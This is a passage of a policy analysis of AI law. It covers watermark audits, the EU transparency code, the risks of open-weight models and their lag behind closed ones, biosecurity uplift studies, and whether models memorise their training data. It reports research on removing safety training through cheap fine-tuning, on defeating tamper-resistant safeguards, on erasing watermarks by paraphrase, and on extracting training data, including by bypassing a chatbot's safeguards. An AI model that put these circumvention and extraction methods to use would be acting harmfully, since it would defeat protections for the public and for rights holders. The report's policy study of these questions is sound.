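Outsiders have found it difficult to check whether a commercial model carries a watermark. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. The test repeatedly asks a model to finish a sentence with a random word from a short list. If the model is watermarked, the text just before the choice should push it towards the same words each time. None of the first ten set-ups found a watermark, although the test did detect one that Desyatirikov had added to a small local model. The test may have missed a watermark in Claude because SynthID skips any run of words it has already marked. If the software also counts words in the prompt as already used, the mark would be missing where the test looks for it.

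In a redesigned test, the share of Fable's responses that used its preferred word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the preceding digits. The effect was 12 points for Sonnet 5 and 7 for Haiku 4.5, two sister models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, which made the result inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance. By November, Anthropic listed both sister models as watermarked. The effect in Sonnet 5 had risen to 47 points and followed the same pattern as Fable's, while the effect in Haiku 4.5 had hardly changed. An unwatermarked model from another developer showed a 59-point effect in the same test, so a large effect alone is weak evidence of a watermark. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence, and Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's result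 too.

Robustness matters for enforcement, but the audit did not measure it. Without the provider's detector, an outsider who finds no mark cannot tell whether the provider failed to add one, an editor removed it or the test missed it. Desyatirikov had no access to Anthropic's detector and has requested it. Anthropic gives access to selected enterprises, among others, and plans to widen it.

### What the EU code requires

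The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out detailed measures for implementing Article 50(2). The final version appeared in June 2026. Signing is voluntary, but by 18 November the part for providers had 103 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic (European Commission, 2026).

The code states that "no single marking technique suffices" for most content that people can share online. It therefore requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs. Text outside such files needs only the watermark, and texts under 200 tokens need no watermark. The drafters say 200 tokens is the shortest length at which current techniques reach "a basic level of reliability", and they expect that length to fall. Because they dated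 the figure and gave a reason for it, it is unusually easy to check. The 98.4% detection rate from 2023 was also for 200-token passages, which gives the figure some support, but only for unedited text with enough freedom in its wording.

The code's glossary defines a watermark as a marker that is "recoverable after content alteration", so a mark that disappears under editing would not count as a watermark. Measure 3.3 is more useful because it requires marking and detection to keep working under "both common alterations and adversarial attacks, to the extent technically feasible". Signatories must ensure that their systems are robust to common alterations, while the more detailed text requires them to assess how well their systems resist deliberate attacks. The text sets no minimum detection rate for either, and signatories may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

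The list of common alterations includes compression, cropping, screenshots and printing followed by scanning. For text, it also includes paraphrasing and translation into another language and back, which text watermarks handle worst. Someone who runs a paragraph through a second AI tool to improve the style may erase the mark as thoroughly as an attacker would, without meaning to hide anything. A signatory whose mark disappears under a full paraphrase has to rely on the words "technically feasible". The drafters partly acknowledge the problem by letting providers restrict detectors for loose text to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because the results may mislead other users.

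Under the Commission's July guidelines, a solution is technically feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology, regardless of that provider's resources. The state of the art means accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest experimental research, and providers must adapt as it develops. The guidelines also state that marking content without offering a way to detect the mark does not satisfy the Act.

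Recital 38 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amending law 2026/1744, gives providers of systems already on the market "a transitional period of four months" from 2 August to adapt "without disrupting the market". Lawmakers did not mention any doubt about whether the marks would work. The period has now ended, and fines for noncompliance have the same ceiling as those for general-purpose models, according to figures from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Another firm, Paul, Weiss, lists a later date, 2 February 2027, for making different providers' watermark detectors work together. That date appears in the code but not in recital 38.

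### Which claim each text relies on

The evidence now refutes the ambitious claim, but the claim may not be outdated in the strict sense, because it never had firm support. *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., March 2023) showed that paraphrasing weakens text watermarks, so experts already disputed the claim when the White House announced the commitments. The evidence against it had grown stronger by the time the EU and California adopted their laws in 2024.

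The White House commitments depend most heavily on the ambitious claim, because their stated purpose included reducing fraud, and fraudsters have a strong incentive to remove a mark. The executive order's phrase "typically difficult to remove" overstated how hard text watermarks are to remove, but the error did little damage because the order did not require companies to mark content and mainly called for a study.

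California's phrase "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" also expresses the ambitious claim. No current image watermark has been shown to meet that description against a capable attacker. The feasibility qualifier saves providers from an impossible duty, but it leaves them and the state to argue about how much difficulty is feasible. The platform duties added in 2025 rely only on the modest claim, which is better supported.

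Article 50(2) can work even if only the modest claim is true. If most providers mark their output and most users leave it alone, platforms can label a large amount of AI content automatically. The guidelines and the code go further by defining robustness to include resistance to adversarial attacks. The guidelines also describe the aim as helping people tell AI content from content "created by humans", which a watermark cannot do in general. Detecting a watermark suggests that a particular provider's system was involved, but text without a detectable watermark may have come from a person, from another company's model, or from somebody rewording marked output.

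China's measures rely least on the ambitious claim, since they require only metadata and allow for content that has lost its label. Regulators still have to enforce the ban on malicious label removal against people who may leave little trace.

To repair such a provision, a drafter can specify the alterations a watermark must survive, a text length, a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate. The provision should also prevent schools, courts and platforms from treating a missing watermark as proof that a person made the content.

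## What laws assume about models with open weights

Developers who publish a model's weights lose control over how people use it, yet several legal texts give them lighter duties than other developers. These texts rely on some mix of four claims: open models are too far behind closed ones to pose much risk, publishing a model reveals the same information as official documents would, the developer's safeguards keep working after release, and someone can correct faults found later.

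### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act has separate open-source exemptions for AI systems, meaning finished products, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12), which Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions* (2024) quotes, exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. Article 5 contains the Act's bans, and Article 50 includes the duty to mark synthetic content. An open image generator must therefore mark its output, even though its users can remove the marking step.

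The exemption for models is narrower. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider that qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model or, if the provider is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

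To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires an extra licence above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have contained such a user threshold, so some of the best-known "open" models fall outside the exemption.

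The exemption ends once a model presents systemic risk, which usually means its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Below that threshold, the Act treats an open model as safe enough to need less supervision.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2024, the year lawmakers adopted the Act, the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, according to an Epoch AI study that Time reported on in November. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos said that if the gap kept widening, regulators could worry less about open models, because any danger would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate.

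Most recent estimates of the lag between open and closed models are shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then finds the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements, including one for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks.

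| Source | Date | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, in Time | November 2024 | General benchmarks | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
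| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months; 6 for the best American model |

The methods disagree even about the same model. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, against Epoch AI's 16 months. Both can be right. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o 71 days earlier, and Llama apparently scored about as well. But Llama was also the open model that finally caught up with the original GPT-4, released in March 2023. Raschka measures how old the new model's level is, while the 16 months measure how long open developers took to reach an older level. A model that overtakes several closed models at once looks good on one measure and late on the other. (Raschka's chart also starts in May 2024, so 71 days may be the longest gap it could show for Llama.)

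The gap also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December.

Open models do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models* suggests that their developers may train on public test questions or very similar tasks, and that the gap between open and closed models could be even wider in real work. The gap measured on private benchmarks may also be overstated, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software can slightly degrade them, and some developers of closed models had partial access to supposedly private tests.

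Researchers also disagree about the trend. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on a different index, shows the gap peaking at almost 10 months in December 2024 and then shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months. The models at these two turning points, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, came out within a month of each other.

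It isn't clear whether open models lag more in cybersecurity than in other areas. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they do. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a smaller lag in cybersecurity for GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short exercises and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network, which had no active defenders.

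The estimate of a year or more is therefore outdated as a description of general capability, although open models still trail closed ones. The inference that they are therefore low risk is weaker, because a model can trail the best and still be dangerous. GLM-5.3, the open model that Epoch AI ranked highest in cybersecurity, was half a year behind the best. Epoch AI nevertheless reported in October 2026 that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six releases.

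The compute threshold does little to separate such models from harmless ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold in the EU AI Act. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, while the original GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 126. The Act presumes that a model like GPT-4 poses systemic risk, but it covers the much more capable Kimi K2.5 as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission designates it individually.

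### The American choice to monitor

In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act. In 2026 policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights and again decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

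The NTIA judged the evidence by marginal risk, meaning the danger that publishing a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Its conclusion remains fairly sound because the agency never claimed that open models were safe.

The timing is harder to defend. Monitoring works best if officials can see a danger in closed models and respond before open models catch up. A gap of a year left some time for that, but with a gap of three to seven months, even a fast legislature may be too late. The AI Act's first amendment was unusually quick and still took about eight months. A US export rule of January 2025 tied its controls to the best open model, so that the controls would change as open models improved. AISI concludes more modestly that the gap gives defenders a short time to prepare.

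### What the studies of biological misuse compared

The best-known early warnings about AI and biological weapons did not measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what the internet already provides. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) described a class exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots about pandemics. Later that year, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) reported on 17 people given access to Llama 2, including a version retrained to stop refusing. Some of them obtained nearly all the key information they were looking for. Neither exercise had a comparison group using only the internet.

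Two trials published in January 2024 included a control group that worked without a language model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research organisation RAND, found no statistically significant difference between plans that teams wrote with a language model and plans written without one. OpenAI tested 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, OpenAI's trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

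Newer models do better on written tasks. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of difficult laboratory questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic found in a planning exercise that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

Good performance on written tests may not carry over to the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site had 153 novices carry out practical tasks. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people finished the sequence that a moderate benefit remains possible.

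A legal text that cites the 2023 exercises as proof of danger claims more than they could support. The 2024 trials offer limited reassurance because the models they tested are now about three years old. Most of the later results come from closed models, but open ones have since reached similar general capability. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.5 scores slightly above o3 and several points above Claude Opus 4, though a general index cannot show whether it matches them in virology.

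### Openness in place of documents

The claim that openness provides transparency comes from ordinary software, where publishing the source code lets a programmer read what the program does. Recital 102 of the AI Act applies the idea to models by presuming "high levels of transparency and openness" if the provider publishes the weights and information on architecture and use.

Published weights let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission, keep an unchanged copy for later comparison and study its internal workings. Outsiders can also count the model's parameters, which makes its training compute easier to estimate. Epoch AI estimates training compute for open models such as Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 but not for closed models of the same period such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

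Exempt providers do not have to keep technical documentation, which covers how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Nobody can recover this information from the model's weights. Outsiders can run new tests, at some expense, but they cannot find out which problems the developer saw before release.

The European Commission's *Recital 104* acknowledges that an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data or how the provider respected copyright, so providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that more complete openness is possible by publishing its model's weights, data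 and training code.

The transparency argument does not explain why an exempt provider outside the EU needs no European representative, since publishing weights does not give the AI Office anyone to contact. The lack of a contact matters more now that Chinese companies make the leading open models.

The claim is partly right, and the part that is wrong was already weak in 2024. A drafter could keep the exemption for anything that can be learned from the published files and still ask for a short record of the developer's tests.

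### Safeguards after release

Developers usually use refusal training, which rewards a model for declining harmful requests, and may also run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. They can keep both safeguards in place if they don't release the model's weights, but someone who downloads an open model can run it without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, researchers had shown how little retraining it takes to undo a model's safety training. In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that they had undone much of the refusal training in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune, with ten examples and less than 20 cents. They also found that even harmless fine-tuning could weaken safeguards. The same month, Lermen and colleagues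 reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had cut that model's refusals to about 1% on two tests for under $200.

Attempts to build more durable safeguards have had mixed results. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained models to keep their safeguards through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes in how an attacker trained the model could defeat such safeguards.

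Removing dangerous material before training looks more promising. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered biological-threat material from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities, and the models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the missing information if someone supplied it in the prompt. The method probably suits specialised knowledge better than hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

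Some developers of open models build in few safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites the nonprofit SaferAI, whose testers found that GLM-5.2 refused none of their offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models but might resist manipulation better than other Chinese open models.

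EU lawmakers addressed this in Recital 12 of Regulation 2026/1744, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. It explains a new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, and also systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list measures that could count as safeguards, and these fare very differently after an open release:

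| Safeguard in Recital 12 | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Refusal training | Cheap retraining can remove it |
| Safe prompts, runtime guardrails, output filters | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Usage restrictions | Survive as licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Abuse detection, notice and action | Work only where a company hosts the model |

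Under Recital 12, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Developers therefore do not have to defeat every possible attack, but it is unclear whether an afternoon of fine-tuning counts as significant. If "significant" refers to effort, the fine-tuning does not qualify and safeguards would have to survive it, but they might not have to if the word refers to the effect on the model. A regulator should say which meaning it intends.

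### The one-third test for modified models

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines treat a modification as an indication of such a change if it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute.

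The Commission made the threshold relative because modifying a large model takes more compute than making the same change to a small one, but it cites no measurement showing that a third is the right fraction. It also admits that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

Llama 3.1-405B shows how far the test can be from a change in behaviour. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose someone fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, far more examples than Qi and colleagues needed. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes:

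6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 520,000 times below the threshold. At Clark's 2024 prices, it would cost around $17 in chip time, or somewhat more in practice, since a model this large needs many chips at once. The resulting model might no longer refuse harmful requests, yet whoever made it would not become a provider under the compute test. To cross the threshold, they would have to train all 405 billion parameters on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of what Meta used.

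Larger modifications can also stay below the threshold if several companies make them. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute, and none would reach a third. If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold for modifying a model below the systemic-risk threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. If the original training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, that is 58 times lower than the threshold for a modifier who knows the figure.

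Further training can also add abilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that the company built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model and got all of the improvement from post-training. The example shows that a model can improve noticeably without new pre-training. The one-third test does not apply to Z.ai, however, because it developed the original model, and its post-training may have been expensive.

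The compute figure is only indicative, so the Commission can still take other factors into account. In its 2026 answers to common questions, the AI Office also considers who has operational control of the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The guidelines also point toward a better solution. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. This implies that providers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and the removal of safeguards is among the easiest to foresee. A provider of an open model with systemic risk should therefore assess the model as if its safeguards had been removed.

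OpenAI did something similar before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 and added at most a little to what existing open models could do in biology. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the AI Act's systemic-risk rules would not normally have required this test. For models below 10^25 FLOP, neither the original provider nor someone who cheaply removes the safeguards has to assess the systemic risk.

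Lawmakers could keep the compute test and add a duty for anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a highly capable model and then publishes the result. This would be narrower than treating every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model as a provider, which would be excessive because most modifications are harmless.

### Correcting a fault after release

Product law often assumes that a manufacturer can fix or recall a faulty product. The AI Act applies this assumption to general-purpose models by letting the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The developer of a closed model can comply by changing or switching off its service. A developer of open weights can stop distributing the files and publish a corrected version, but cannot change or recall the copies that people already have. In 2024 Time cited a Reuters report that Chinese institutions linked to the military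 had built a tool on an old version of Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can still replace a faulty version or block abusive customers. A fix can therefore protect ordinary users from an accidental fault, but it won't stop someone who prefers the faulty version and has kept a copy.

Recital 12 takes account of this difference. When someone gets around a system's safeguards, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". This avoids requiring corrections that a provider can't make, but a provider could argue that it owes little after release because it chose a form of release that makes correction difficult. A regulator can answer that the recital also requires the safeguards to be adequate when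 the provider puts the system on the market. The regulator can therefore reasonably demand more evidence before release if the provider will be less able to correct the system afterward.

At least one developer has treated the release of weights as its last chance to make a model safer. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights while it finished safety work. A rule could require developers of highly capable open models to follow the same order, first offering the model as a hosted service, then fixing the problems that users and testers find, and only then publishing the weights.

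## Guidance on whether trained models contain their training data

A trained language model's file contains only numbers, its statistical weights, but numbers can encode text, as they do in every word-processor file. The fact that a model holds only weights therefore doesn't show that it holds no personal data or copies of works. The claim that it does show this appears in regulators' guidance and in court filings rather than in a statute.

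The claim sounded right partly because models are so much smaller than their training data. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026) point out in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, a presentation from Germany's federal data protection authority, that Meta trained Llama 3-70B on 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text. The model's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The text is over 400 times larger, so the model cannot hold most of it word for word. But the model is large enough to store individual books, such as the first Harry Potter novel, which takes up less than half a megabyte.

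If trained models did not contain their training data, a company could keep a model on its servers without processing personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and people could not demand that a developer erase their data from the weights. Copyright owners could sue over copying during training or over a model's output, but not over distribution of the model itself. If models do contain their training data, everyone who hosts an open-weight model may be storing copies of protected works.

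### The Hamburg paper

The best-known regulatory version is HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published on 15 July 2024. The authority wanted to fill a gap, since regulators had hardly taken any positions on language models, according to *Hamburger Thesen zum Personenbezug von Large Language Models* (2024). Its argument has four steps:

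1. Software splits text into tokens before a model processes it. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which identifies anyone.
2. Training records only how tokens relate, for example that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does.
3. EU case law treats information as personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, as an IP address or an exam answer can. Token fragments and their relationships do not.
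4. Researchers can make models reproduce training data, but this takes expertise and money and may be illegal, so it does not count as a reasonably likely way to identify someone.

The authority concluded that storing a model is not processing, that rights of access and erasure apply only to a system's inputs and outputs, and that unlawful training does not make it unlawful for someone else to use the model.

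By the reasoning in the first two steps, a personnel file would not contain personal data either, because its individual letters do not identify anyone. The answer depends on whether someone can recover the sequence. The fourth step is stronger, but it relies on a judgement about cost, which changes over time.

The authority also cited Danish guidance from 2023 that compared a model to a statistical report. But researchers had already shown that language models, unlike a report of averages, sometimes reproduce individual entries from their data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, checked the 1,800 that seemed most likely to be memorized, and found 604 that matched the training data word for word. Some contained names and contact details. In a 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to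 repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began printing training text, and they recovered over 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in queries.

The Hamburg authority cited both studies but described reproduction as something observed in fine-tuned models, although GPT-2 was not fine-tuned. The authority discounted the $200 figure because it left out the researchers' expertise and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text. That is a fair objection when the aim is to prove large-scale memorisation, meaning that a model has retained passages it can reproduce. But someone can recognise their own home address in a chatbot's answer without making that comparison.

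The Swiss law firm VISCHER took a more careful view at the time. It treated the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model contained personal data depended on who could use the model and what they were likely to ask.

### What it means for a model to store a passage

The chance that a language model writes a whole passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the ones before it. Suppose a prompt leads into a 50-token passage and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9:

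0.9^50 ≈ 0.005

The passage appears about once in 200 tries. The chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.00515)^1000 ≈ 0.99

Small changes in the probability per token make an enormous difference:

| Probability per token | Chance in one try | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 × 10^-16 | 9 × 10^-13 |
| 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
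| 0.99 | 0.61 | Practically 1 |

These figures assume that the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many systems can instead be set to always pick the most likely token. When each correct token has a probability of 0.9, it is always the most likely one, so the passage would appear on every try with that setting. The same weights therefore give a success rate of half a percent or 100%, depending on a setting outside the model.

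The claim that "the model does not store the text" is true in that nobody can open the file and find the passage, and most single random samples fail to produce it. But a user who keeps sampling will almost certainly get the passage, even though the prompt did not contain it, and in that sense the claim is false. The Hamburg authority suggested that such matches could be coincidences. Coincidence could explain matches on stock phrases, but unfamiliar prose is usually harder for a model to predict than text in the 0.5 row of the table, and even in that row a match would essentially never happen.

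### Whole books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to entire books. They gave open models 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this along the text. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50% chance of reproducing made up 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. A 50% chance over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 0.986 per token. For an earlier Llama model of similar size, the figure was only about 4% of the novel, so newer models do not necessarily memorise less.

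The figure was much lower for most books, and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, it was 0.13%. Harry Potter is quoted all over the internet, and repetition in the training data is one of the main causes of memorisation. Kadrey was the lead plaintiff in an American lawsuit against Meta. The judge in that case found little proof that the model reproduced the plaintiffs' books and did not consider whether its weights were copies, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

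Commercial chatbots have filters and refusal training that might prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested four of them by giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue, then measuring how much of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact blocks. For the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3% without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after the researchers had bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. The set-ups differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, and all four have since been superseded. But the results refute the claim that trained models never contain their training data, and they weaken the argument that extraction always takes unusual skill.

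Memorisation studies are less informative about personal data than about copyright. Bortnikov and Gosten note that when Germany's federal data protection authority consulted on the subject in 2025, many studies measured memorisation in general rather than memorisation of personal data. Data protection law is also broader in scope, because copyright protects an author's wording, whereas someone's date of birth is personal data however a model phrases it. Pesch (2025) argues in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* that users can extract such facts with prompts as simple as "Who is…". A test for exact passages would miss many of these facts.

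### The European opinion and Hamburg's retreat

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, the board answered that they are not always anonymous. It explained that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when encoded.

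The EDPB accepts that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, provided the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including new technology. They can therefore require less testing of an internal tool than of a public model, which an unknown number of people may attack in unknown ways.

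Regulators can apply this test to new research without amending it, but it doesn't specify the number of attempts, which the calculation shows to be decisive. An authority might consider a 0.5% chance of extracting a passage per attempt insignificant if it has one user in mind, but obviously significant if it has a million in mind. A regulator could fix this by specifying the kinds of data to test, the number of attempts, the sampling settings and the success rate that counts as too high.

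Hamburg has since given up its position. In May 2025 HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) warned users that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into models. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority explicitly abandoned its view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's training. The clearest confirmation is HmbBfDI's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, which states that the EDPB opinion replaces the Hamburg theses. The report does not call the theses wrong, and presents them mainly as a distinction between a model, the "engine", and the system built around it, the "vehicle". The PDF of the 2024 paper still sets out the original theses and does not mention the EDPB opinion.

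The change made less practical difference than one might expect. The 2024 paper had already told organisations to guard against extraction, although it said the models held no personal data. In October 2025 the authority finished reviewing LLMoin, a chatbot for Hamburg's civil servants, and accepted its filters and list of blocked terms as sufficient for a limited group of internal users. Organisations must now also check whether a model's developer trained it lawfully. The authority considers lawful training almost impossible to prove for large language models.

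Others still defend the original claim. Of the 30 respondents to the federal consultation, a sixth said that models are always anonymous, a sixth said that they never are, and the rest wanted to decide based on risk. Bitkom (2025), a German technology industry association, argued that models encode statistical relationships rather than store data. BVDW (2025), which represents digital businesses, wrote that models are not databases of retrievable personal data. The digital policy association D64 (2025), however, argued that a model open to unlimited users can hardly ever count as anonymous.

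### Copyright guidance and the two November rulings

In a May 2025 pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, the US Copyright Office took the view that copying a model's weights can infringe copyright only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from the works in question. As with the EDPB opinion, applying this test requires examining the particular model.

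In *GEMA v OpenAI*, GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed the Munich Regional Court that ChatGPT would reproduce well-known song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the court held that both memorisation in the model and the output were acts of reproduction, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. According to Taylor Wessing, the judges found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the model and left open how memorisation works in detail. According to Hogan Lovells, they considered it irrelevant that the model stores probability values instead of a plain copy, and they ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. The probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%, according to a summary on Mondaq, so they fall near the bottom row of the table above.

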